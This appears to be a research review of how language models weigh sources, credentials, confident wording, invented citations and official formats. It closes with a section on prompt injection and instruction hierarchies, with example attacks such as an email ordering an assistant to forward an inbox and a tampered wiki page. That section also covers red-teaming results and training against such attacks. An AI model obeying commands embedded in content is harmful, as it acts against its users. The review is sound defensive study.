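*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which document a model follows when two disagree, as search results often do. It used pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, products and other things that no model could know about. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. Thirteen open models chose between the two versions, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. The study measured how far the source labels shifted each model's probabilities. Every pair appeared in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

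All 13 models gave more weight to a table with any source than to one marked "No source available". They ranked sources similarly, with government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models placed both institutions above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Most models still chose one of the two versions when they could say that the question couldn't be answered.

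Academic titles had only a weak effect, while professors and physicians had a large effect in the exam experiments, probably because their expertise was relevant to the questions. A board-certified physician has special knowledge of a medical question, but a doctorate gives a stranger no special knowledge of when an invented person was born. A government registry would have a record of the birth date.

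Schuster and colleagues also show that repetition can reverse the ranking of sources. When they set a government table against two identical tables from different social media users, all 13 models leaned towards the social media version. Adding the second table caused an average shift of 34 percentage points. This shift came almost entirely from repeating the text rather than from the second user's support. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points.

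A reader who weighs evidence would ignore the second copy, so this result doesn't fit the ordinary use of evidence. People make a similar mistake, known as the illusory truth effect, but a model might also follow repeated text for a simpler reason, such as a general tendency to reproduce what has appeared twice. Either way, someone who wants a model to ignore an official source may not need to impersonate one if copying a false claim onto several pages works as well.

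Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma 3 model to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In a contest between a government source and an unattributed table, this cut the effect of repetition by 79% and preserved 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. The improvement extended to kinds of source the model had not seen in this training.

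Because the facts were invented, the models had not learned an answer in training, so even a label with a small effect could decide which answer they gave. These experiments show which sources a model follows when it has no other basis for choosing, but not that a government label would change an answer it had already learned.

### When the label outweighs the content

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used the names of real publishers, which have existing reputations. They gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers that had the same meaning but were labelled with different publishers, and asked which was better by some standard, such as journalistic quality. If the models judged only by content, they would choose each publisher about half the time. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred some publishers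 over others, and these models tended to rank the publishers similarly.

The preferences depended on the subject. For papers on health, GPT-4.1-Mini and the other models favoured medical journals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for those papers, but 19% for papers on computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The models were evidently using knowledge of what each source is good at, rather than favouring the most famous name.

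The models used other information less sensibly. Some ranked accounts with fewer followers above those with more, and several treated a source's founding year differently from its equivalent age in years. Associated Press Fact Check won 80% of its comparisons under its own name, but only 53% under its X handle. A model that can't connect a handle with its owner may also fail to detect an impostor using a similar one.

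In a more realistic test, the models chose among news articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that pairs left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Showing the publishers' names changed which articles they picked. Khan and colleagues then swapped the names, and most of the larger models picked right-leaning articles more often when these appeared under a left-leaning or centrist publisher's name. An earlier finding that models favour left-leaning news may therefore partly reflect a preference for certain publishers. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for certain sources, and sometimes strengthened it.

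Some of this may not be an error. A publisher's reputation is reasonable evidence of its journalistic standards, especially when the model can't check the facts in a story. The swapped labels show that a source's name can outweigh an article's content, but the task had no correct answer, so they don't show that names made the models less accurate.

The origin of these preferences is also unclear. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for publishers' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the models' rankings. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often but ranked high. This rules out the idea that the preferences simply reflect how often human text mentions a publisher near that phrase, but models could still learn from what writers say about a publisher as well as how often they mention it. Two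 models built from the same base model also had markedly different preferences, so later training must have changed the preferences of at least one.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' recommendations depend on authors, venues and citation counts, which researchers use to judge each other. Eight models read ten computer-science papers at a time and recommended one in answer to a research question. In one version, the experimenters swapped these details between high-ranking and low-ranking papers but kept the titles and abstracts the same. The swap changed the recommendation 39% of the time. High-ranking papers received 52% of recommendations with their own details and 33% after the swap.

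The 39% figure probably overstates the effect. The models ran at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, so a few recommendations might have changed even without the swap. The swap also didn't consistently move models towards the most prestigious alternative, as only 41% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher overall authority score.

Another version inflated the prestige of one middling paper and left the rest unchanged. Of the recommendations that changed, 68% moved towards higher authority, but the inflated papers received only 27.1% of recommendations, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Adding false prestige to one paper is evidently much less effective than the swap might suggest.

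In a preliminary experiment on three small models, the venue mattered most, followed by the authors' citation records. The authors' institutions hardly mattered. The eight models in the main experiment changed between 22% (GPT-5.4) and 63% (the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B) of their recommendations after a swap. The three commercial models changed the smallest shares. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that more thorough post-training explains this, but the models also differ in size and many other ways.

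Models' explanations were a poor guide to what had influenced them, and made the instructions look much more effective than they were. With a neutral prompt, 32% of explanations mentioned prestige. A strict instruction to judge only the abstract cut that to 8%, but the share of recommendations that changed after a swap fell only from 44% to 31%. With a milder instruction to ignore fame and citation counts, recommendations changed slightly more often across the three commercial models combined.

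### Official texts and invented citations

Lawyers have good reason to defer to official texts, because a regulation is itself the law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions about how pairs of European Union acts affect each other, for example when one repeals another. They gave models the original acts, then versions with altered dates, exceptions or relations between provisions. The instructions allowed models to discount any text that seemed incomplete or misleading. The models had trouble telling useful legal texts from misleading ones, and the larger models were worse at resisting the false ones. In medicine, by contrast, models reliably benefited from accurate reference texts.

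This experiment changed the claim and kept the source the same, whereas the others varied the source. It shows that models trust official-looking documents even when the contents are false, but not how much of that trust comes from the official source, because no version presented the same text as a blog post. Such trust is sometimes appropriate. A model working as a legal assistant, for example, should rely on the published text of an EU regulation over its own memory of when the regulation took effect.

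Other experiments suggest that prestige may not matter. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, each with a real citation, an invented one or none. The invented citations named journals from four levels of prestige. Error rates differed by less than four percentage points across the levels and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige. The cited authors' surnames made no meaningful difference either.

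Citations affected the models' answers, but not always in the direction that deference would predict. Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate in every model, by 3 to 22 points, although deferring to the citation would have led to the right answer. With false claims, invented citations reduced errors in Llama 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Those three models were therefore less likely to accept a claim, true or false, when it came with a citation. That looks more like suspicion than trust, though Khurana and colleagues attribute the added errors on true claims to authority pressure. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, citations raised errors on both true and false claims, which suggests that the citations may simply have been distracting.

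In the studies that found an effect of venue, the model recommended one paper out of ten, so it could compare venues, and venue is a plausible reason to read one paper before another. A model that judges a single claim sees only one journal's name and has nothing to compare it to. Half the citations for those claims also came from the wrong field, such as a law journal cited for a scientific fact, where a journal's fame adds no support. Prestige counts for more when it is relevant to the question, and the same contrast appears between Schuster's academic titles, which had a weak effect, and Mammen's physicians, who had a strong one.

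### When the expert is the user

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about expertise. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, each preceded by a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models agreed with the user 64% of the time. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. The researchers concluded that models don't represent a user's expertise internally.

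They also rewrote the same descriptions in the third person, so that the opinion belonged to someone other than the user. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model agreed with the wrong opinion. The last three models are older and were not trained as assistants.

| Model | User is a beginner | User is an expert | Someone else is a beginner | Someone else is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
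| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that models agreed less with other people than with the user, by an average of 13.6 points. But the table also shows that when the opinion was someone else's, all four models trained as assistants agreed more with an expert than with a beginner, by 6 to 11 points. When the user claimed the same expertise, agreement stayed level or fell slightly. This partly reconciles the results with the exam experiments, where the physician and the student were always third parties. Perhaps the user's opinion already has so much influence that a credential adds nothing.

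The third-person effect is still smaller than the physician's, possibly because of the wording. Wang and colleagues used general descriptions such as "rookie", "practitioner" and "expert", while the largest effect in the exam experiments came from a professional qualification. They also put the opinion before the question, but in the exam experiments it came immediately before the answer.

Their claim that models don't represent expertise is too strong. It rests on two models whose internal activity was very similar whether the user was a beginner or an expert, but even a small difference in that activity can affect the answer. Both models did respond to expertise in the third-person results, and Mammen and colleagues found an internal direction for expertise in other models in their steering experiment.

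The term "authority bias" adds to the confusion because Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, use it for a tendency to favour information from the user over information from a database, even when the user is wrong. They found this in six widely used models. In this sense, the user is the authority even without a title, and the model might reject information from an excellent reference work. A model could easily favour a physician over a student when it reads about them and still favour the user over a retrieved document.

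This also matters for the other experiments, because most of them put the named source in the user's message. The line about nine experts begins "I asked", and people rarely mention an expert's answer unless they take it seriously. Some of the expert's apparent influence could therefore come from the user who quotes the expert. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to present the same endorsement outside the user's message, such as in a tool result, where Kumar and Chopra placed their "verified source".

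## Does confident or official-looking text work without a named source?

Text can sound authoritative without naming anyone if it is confident, technical, neatly formatted or full of references. Mammen and colleagues found that models represent an expert's title and an expert's writing style in partly the same way, so the style might change their answers as the title does. Testing this requires changing how a claim is written while keeping the claim and its author the same, and few experiments do both.

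### Two early findings

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) mainly tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They followed trivia questions with one of fifty openings for the model to continue, as in "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's". GPT-3 got 47% right after tentative openings and 40% after confident ones. Verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true, caused most of the drop. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named the right capital for 14% of countries, while many other openings produced perfect scores. GPT-4 showed a weaker version of the pattern on one set of questions, with 82% right after hedges and 79% after expressions of certainty.

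None of these openings suggested an answer, so the model had nothing to defer to. The result probably comes from patterns in the training text. In a popular collection of such text, Zhou and colleagues found that tentative phrases on question-and-answer websites tend to accompany answers, while confident ones tend to accompany questions. This fits the human-text explanation, because a model that imitates such pages would be more likely to produce a good answer after "I think", whatever the words mean.

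Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave five assistants yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each question came with two real web paragraphs that supported opposite answers, and the assistants had to rely on those paragraphs alone. They measured how often the assistants' answers agreed with each paragraph when it was paired with opposing ones. They then had another model edit the paragraphs, such as by adding scientific references or making the tone more objective or more confident. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

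The changes in style made no difference or did slight harm compared with the control. Paragraphs won much more often when they began with a claim to be relevant to the question. Relevance therefore mattered more than scholarly style, at least for assistants from 2023. But some edits rewrote whole paragraphs, and a technical rewrite might have obscured a paragraph's answer as well as making it sound more expert.

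### Certain and hesitant versions of the same claim

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, controlled the wording more tightly. The experiment used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven preliminary trials. Ni added a note endorsing a wrong option, worded either "The answer is B" or "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure", and changed nothing else. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher with the certain note. When a persuasive but false argument followed the note, the difference was 27 points. The model made these errors even though it wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each answer.

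Ni also changed the note's author. Crediting the note to the session's organiser or a named professor, instead of another participant, added about 10 points of error to a bare note and about 25 to a note with an argument. The note's certainty therefore mattered at least as much as its author. Only the effect of certainty was reliable again with a second, independently written set of prompts. Similarly, in a comparison of 14 models by Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), which Ni cites, confidence and an external source had strong effects, while claims of expertise or rank had hardly any.

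Length doesn't explain why the false arguments worked. When Ni replaced the argument with everyday sentences of about the same length, on subjects such as morning fog and growing tomatoes, the error rate was 4 to 7 points lower than with the note alone.

The comparison of certain and hesitant notes has no neutral condition, and neither does Hovland and Weiss's comparison of trusted and distrusted names. The certain note, "The answer is B", is a plain statement rather than an emphatic one. Doubt may have reduced the hesitant note's influence without confidence adding any to the certain note's.

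Evidence from another task supports that reading. *Style over Substance?* (2026) examined how models score scientific papers as peer reviewers. The experiment varied hedges, which express doubt, separately from boosters, which express certainty. Adding hedges consistently lowered scores, but adding boosters did not reliably raise them. Removing boosters from confident versions made a significant difference for only one reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which preferred the version that kept them.

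Discounting a hesitant claim is reasonable, but how Ni's model responded to the plain one is harder to defend. Anyone can write "The answer is B", so a model that gets a question right every time should rarely change its answer because of those words alone.

Confident wording sways a model much less when it can compare the wrong answer with the right one. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked three models to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. They made the false answers assertive ("It is definitively established that...") and the true ones hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the true answer on 99% of questions, and the other two models did so on 92% and 93%. In Ni's experiment, by contrast, only the wrong option came with an endorsement.

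### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

Hospital records are written in a clipped, technical style that sounds official. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) tested whether 20 models would detect false medical advice in such records and in online posts. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several trained specifically for medicine.

According to Mount Sinai's statement *Can Medical AI Lie?*, its researchers added one false recommendation to each real hospital discharge summary they used. One was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios written by doctors. In a neutral prompt, they asked the models to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated.

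Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with that prompt, the models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of the hospital notes and 8.9% of the Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that for these models the wording of a claim matters more than its truth.

The design can't support that conclusion because the Reddit posts and the hospital notes contained different false claims. Science-Based Medicine wrongly describes the posts as the same claims in a casual style. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, doctors chose 140 posts that repeated common health rumours, including one about rectal garlic. The false lines added to hospital notes included advice to avoid citrus before laboratory tests and to dissolve a laxative in hot water. Many web pages probably debunk the garlic rumour, whereas the citrus advice sounds like something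 a nurse might say. A discharge summary also surrounds one false line with many true ones, so a model has to find the error as well as recognise it.

The doctors' own scenarios were also clinical, but the models accepted few of the false claims in them, so a clinical setting isn't enough to make models accept a false claim. To measure the effect of format, researchers would have to write each false claim both as a line in a hospital note and as a Reddit post.

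To test appeals to authority, Omar and colleagues held the claims constant and presented each text again with ten kinds of faulty argument, one of which credited the advice to a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience. Across all the material, the clinician's endorsement raised acceptance from about 32% to 34.6% (the second figure is from Medical Brief). It increased acceptance in the hospital notes and the doctors' scenarios but made no material difference to the Reddit posts. Telling the models that many people supported the advice cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

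An increase of under three points is far smaller than the effect of a physician's hint in Mammen's exam experiments. The task may explain the difference. Omar and colleagues asked the models to look for false information and also to report any logical fallacy, which would make them less likely to accept obvious rhetoric. The question also changed from whether the advice contained anything incorrect, in the neutral prompt, to whether the statement is correct, in the example of an authority prompt in Science-Based Medicine. That change alone could shift acceptance by a few points.

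Acceptance rates also varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while a small Gemma 3 model accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) averaged above 45%. Those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%.

### Invented references in front of AI judges

Developers often use models as judges to compare answers, and some of those judgements are used in preference training, as GPT-4's were in UltraFeedback. If such a judge favoured answers with scholarly-looking references, training could reward an assistant for supplying them. For this reason, Ye and colleagues included invented citations in CALM, a set of bias tests, and they described judges as trusting these citations.

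*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated CALM's tests with two judges from CALM's period and five from 2026. Each judge compared a better answer with a worse one. The researchers then added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one of the answers. CALM put citations on the worse answer in its examples, but Lukassen and colleagues tested them on each answer in turn. They also tested each answer with padding, which repeats an answer's content, and with rewrites in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

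The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the share of verdicts for the altered answer, in percentage points.

| Judge | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Padding on better answer | Emotional tone on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 | +9 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 | −4 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 | −19 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 | −12 | −55 |
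| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 | −11 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 | −10 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 | −18 | −68 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with invented citations, but all the newer judges avoided them, as did eight cheaper models that return only a probability for each option. For the typical model in this cheaper group, accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer carried the citation, which would have looked like good judgement if the researchers had tested only that case. But accuracy fell to 41% when the better answer carried the citation, so the models were reacting to the citation rather than to the quality of the answer.

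The judges may still have been sensible to avoid these citations, because some were absurd. One answer about a young bird leaving its nest came with a quotation credited to Nelson Mandela. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges were wrong to avoid the invented ones. Three of the models that Khurana and colleagues tested also avoided invented citations.

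Yin and colleagues found the opposite in another version of their test, where the false answers cited invented studies by researchers at universities such as MIT and the true answers cited nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71%, and a Gemma 4 model 51%, which is about chance. They did not test the unaltered answers, so exactly how much the citations changed these scores is unknown. But the same models did far better on questions from the same collection when the false answer merely sounded certain, so the citations probably misled them.

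Yin's false answers cited a study to support a factual claim, where a reader might expect a source. Lukassen's citations, by contrast, appeared in brackets at the end of replies to all sorts of requests, including code and role play, where they added nothing. Yin's answers also differed in truth, while Lukassen's differed in general quality, which a pointless reference might well reduce. Neither experiment isolates the effect of scholarly style, because a citation also names a source. Yin's false answers contained academic jargon as well, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the names.

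Warning the judges about false authority before they chose raised accuracy to 91% for Opus and 75% for Gemma. Asking the judges to review their verdicts afterwards helped less. Of Opus's 106 mistakes, the review corrected 28 and the advance warning 62. During the review, Opus usually recognised that the citation was invented and the claim was false, but still called its original verdict unbiased.

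### Padding, formatting and tone

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often. The 2026 judges chose the better answer less often when it was padded. Padding the worse answer, which they seldom chose anyway, hardly changed their choices. All of these judges had instructions to ignore length.

Emotional tone had by far the largest effect in the table, but Lukassen and colleagues could not separate the effect of emotion from that of clarity. Both answers in the test were correct and differed mainly in clarity, and an angry or tearful rewrite can easily make an answer less clear. If emotion itself makes an answer less credible, the flat tone of an official document could be an advantage. However, a penalty for anger does not show that official language earns more trust than ordinary calm prose.

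Professional formatting had little effect in a test by Yin and colleagues. They formatted wrong solutions to mathematics problems with typeset equations, headings and labelled steps, and left the right solutions in plain text. The three judges still chose the right solution 98%, 95% and 91% of the time, so formatting misled each of them on at most one question in ten. Judges can check the steps of a mathematical solution however it is formatted, so formatting might matter more where they can't check the content.

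### A disease that did not exist

People have also planted scholarly-looking falsehoods outside the laboratory. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on computer screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted before expert review) about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the condition "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these replies answered questions about eyelid colour that never mentioned the disease.

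The team had made the hoax easy to spot. They gave the lead author a name that translates as "lying loser", thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements, and wrote in at least one paper that it was entirely made up. Some scientists cited the preprints too, probably without reading them.

The bixonimania case shows that several chatbots can pass fabricated papers on to users as medical information, despite plain warnings in the text. Nobody had written about bixonimania before the hoax, so no reliable page contradicted it and no model could have learned the truth about it in training. The case therefore doesn't show models abandoning a correct answer. It is closer to Schuster's experiment, in which models chose between tables about invented people.

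The case also cannot show that the academic format was responsible, because the blog posts appeared alongside the preprints and the chatbots might have repeated the blog posts even without the preprints. To test this properly, researchers would need to publish one invented disease only in preprints and another only in forum posts, then count how often chatbots repeat each. They would also have to count the replies that express doubt, which rarely make the news.

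### Which surface features have an effect of their own?

The best evidence is that models give less weight to text that expresses doubt. Ni's model was less persuaded by a hesitant version of a claim than by a plain version from the same author, and AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers with more hedges. Stating a claim more emphatically has no reliable effect. Padding now tends to count against an answer. An emotional tone does too, though the loss of clarity may explain that result.

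The evidence that official format matters is much weaker than the headlines about hospital notes suggest, because no experiment here put the same false claim into both an official document and an informal one. Invented references clearly change verdicts, but in opposite directions in different experiments. They also name a source, so they don't test the effect of looking scholarly on its own. All of the judges had helpfulness training, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, favoured the invented references and the 2026 judges avoided them. This also counts against the simple rule that helpfulness training makes models trust whatever looks authoritative.

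## Do models obey text that only sounds authorised?

A model reading an email for its user may believe a false claim in it and give a wrong answer, or it may obey a command in it and act against the user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant that opens a note about a meeting, finds a command to forward the whole inbox to the sender, and carries it out. Developers train models specifically to resist such commands, so they are a good test of whether training can make a model respond to where a text came from rather than how it sounds.

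### How a model learns who is speaking

An application marks each message's channel with special tokens, then joins the messages into one sequence. The model processes the markers and the words together.

A conventional operating system runs its own core code in a privileged mode and limits what other programs can access. Wallace and colleagues compare the language models of 2024 to a computer that runs every instruction in the privileged mode, including those from strangers.

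The markers carry authority only because post-training teaches models to rank, for example, a system message above a web page. Developers fix the set of labels during that training, and according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn to work with fewer than five levels of authority. Nobody knows yet whether they can handle many more, which an agent might need to do if it takes instructions from dozens of people and programs.

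Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking more from a text's style than from its label. The writer of a web page can therefore influence which speaker a model attributes the page to, even though the application controls the labels.

### Commands inside content

*Prompt injection* means inserting instructions that subvert what an application's designer intended. In a *direct* injection, the user types the instructions, for example to make a translation service do some other job. In an *indirect* injection, the instructions are in third-party material, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never see them. The damage depends on what the application can do. A chatbot without tools might produce an odd reply, while an agent with access to private files could leak them.

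A model can't find prompt injections just by looking for orders. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes an assistant that receives an email through a tool, after its system message has forbidden it to share project details outside the organisation. Depending on the conversation, the same email is either just something to read or amounts to a request for those details. A filter that inspected only the email couldn't tell the two cases apart.

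### The rule that developers intend

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a rule that their models should treat instructions inside documents and tool results only as information. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 contrasts this with "commands that must be heeded", and OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 ranks such text as "No Authority". OpenAI changed the *Model Spec* again in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention this rule.

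The rule also covers text from other AI systems. If Claude sends copies of itself to do parts of a job, it should not obey instructions in their reports just because another Claude wrote them. OpenAI also puts the assistant's own earlier messages in the lowest rank.

A text can have authority if someone of higher rank has delegated it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for conflicting instructions, gives the example of a system message that tells an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's decision then has the system's authority. A document that merely claims to contain an official decision does not gain authority by appearing in a tool result.

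When people give text authority implicitly, as with a project's README file, OpenAI relies on the model's judgement. The model should follow instructions in a file if they are clearly intended and low-risk, ignore them if they are clearly unrelated to the task, and ask the user if they may be intended but could cause serious harm. An instruction file in the project folder deserves more trust than a text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

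In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An intruder has edited the page to add an instruction to disable two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and check with the user, because an IT department is unlikely to want that. The user did authorise the page, so the model can't detect the tampering from the user's request or from where the text appears. It has to judge whether the IT department would plausibly have written the instructions, and a more careful intruder could write ones that pass this test.

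### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the ranking. They distinguished lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from those that conflict with them or are unrelated to them. For instance, a car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

To make examples of the first kind, they split a request for, say, a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts and placed the parts in different channels. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message. For the second kind, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

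For web pages, they started with existing examples of a model answering questions with a browser. They trained another model to write injections, inserted these into the search results, and kept the original answer as the correct one. This first version of the method treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which are also the standard methods for making a model helpful.

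The new model was more robust on all the main tests, by up to 63%, than a model trained similarly but without these examples. It also resisted types of attack the examples didn't cover, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking in a system message worked much less well than training. On two tests, though, the new model did worse with harmless requests, some of which the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

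*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, uses tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, and a lower-ranking message conflicts with it. A short program, rather than human judgement, checks whether the answer followed the rule. While GPT-5-Mini trained on these tasks, an attacker model kept revising the lower-ranking messages to find wording that would make the model break the rules. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. When trained without these tasks, the model refused harmless requests much more often.

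The table gives the percentage of tests in which GPT-5-Mini behaved correctly.

| Test | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of robustness | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| System against user instructions | 84 | 95 |
| System against developer instructions | 86 | 86 |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's internal test | 44 | 100 |
| Prompt injection, CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, and the attackers could refine their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. When a second copy of the retrained model checked its answers, the figure fell to 7.1%.

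The perfect score on prompt injection is limited evidence because that test used a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against the finished model on their own tasks, the attacker's success rate started low but kept climbing. The paid attackers also worked on those tasks, rather than hiding commands in web pages for an agent to find. The best evidence of improvement is therefore about conflicts between instructions in general, and there is less evidence about agents that browse the web.

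### Labels against wording

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested how much the system and user labels matter when two harmless instructions conflict. They put a formatting rule in the system message and its opposite in the user's message. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. They used 100 writing tasks and six pairs of rules, and tested each pair with the rules in both positions.

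The table shows how often six models followed the system's rule when the prompts were short. In the last column, the system message also included an instruction to always follow the rule.

| Model | One rule, no conflict (%) | System's rule against the user's (%) | The same, with emphasis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
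| Claude | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

All six models could follow the rules, but they usually broke the system's rule when the user contradicted it. They didn't always obey the user instead, since an answer could break both rules. The models also preferred some rules to others, whether the system or the user gave them. They seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama 70B did so most often, in 20% of its answers, and followed the system's rule in only 31% of those.

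Emphasising the rule helped every model, although the rule stayed in the same channel. The extra words had some of the effect that the label should have had.

These models are older than GPT-5-Mini, which chose correctly in 84% of conflicts between system and user on OpenAI's test even before its extra training. The two tests differ too much to measure progress by comparing their scores, but models can evidently follow labels more reliably than they did in Geng's experiment. The stakes in that experiment were also low. A user who asks for a short blog post probably wants one, and a model that writes it makes a much smaller mistake than one that forwards an inbox to a stranger.

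Titles and reputations could also influence obedience. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes tests from *Control Illusion* that put both rules in a single user message. The message attributes one rule to a CEO and the other to an intern, one to a paper in *Nature* and the other to a personal blog, or one to the majority of surveyed experts and the other to a minority.

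A model that follows the CEO over the intern in such a test breaks none of the developers' rules, because both instructions have the user's level of authority. The model may just be applying its knowledge that CEOs outrank interns. Researchers would have to put the CEO's instruction in the lower-ranking channel and the intern's in the higher-ranking one to test whether a job title can override the channel's rank.

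Social cues can change what a model agrees to do. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that persuasion principles such as authority raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations.

### Labelling every word

Special tokens mark only where a message begins and ends, so a model reading a long web page has to keep track of a marker that may be thousands of words back. A change to the model's architecture could label each token with its role instead. Models convert every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Wu and colleagues to add a second embedding that represents the token's role. The word "forward" would then be represented by different numbers in a user's message and in a web page.

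Someone who writes a web page can imitate a user's style but can't alter the role embeddings. That should make the true channel harder for the model to overlook, and Wallace and colleagues suggested something similar as a next step. The model would still have to learn from examples how to treat each role. Role embeddings also wouldn't help with the altered wiki page, which really did arrive through the channel it seemed to come from.

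A stricter remedy is to train a model to ignore all instructions in the data it works on, as Chen and colleagues did in 2024. This suits a translation service, which should translate a command like any other sentence, but not a coding assistant, whose user expects it to follow the instructions in a project's files.

### Does instruction training cause the weakness or repair it?

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that training models to follow instructions can make them more likely to comply with malicious ones. If nearly every instruction in the training examples is one the model should follow, training does little to teach it to distinguish instructions by who wrote them.

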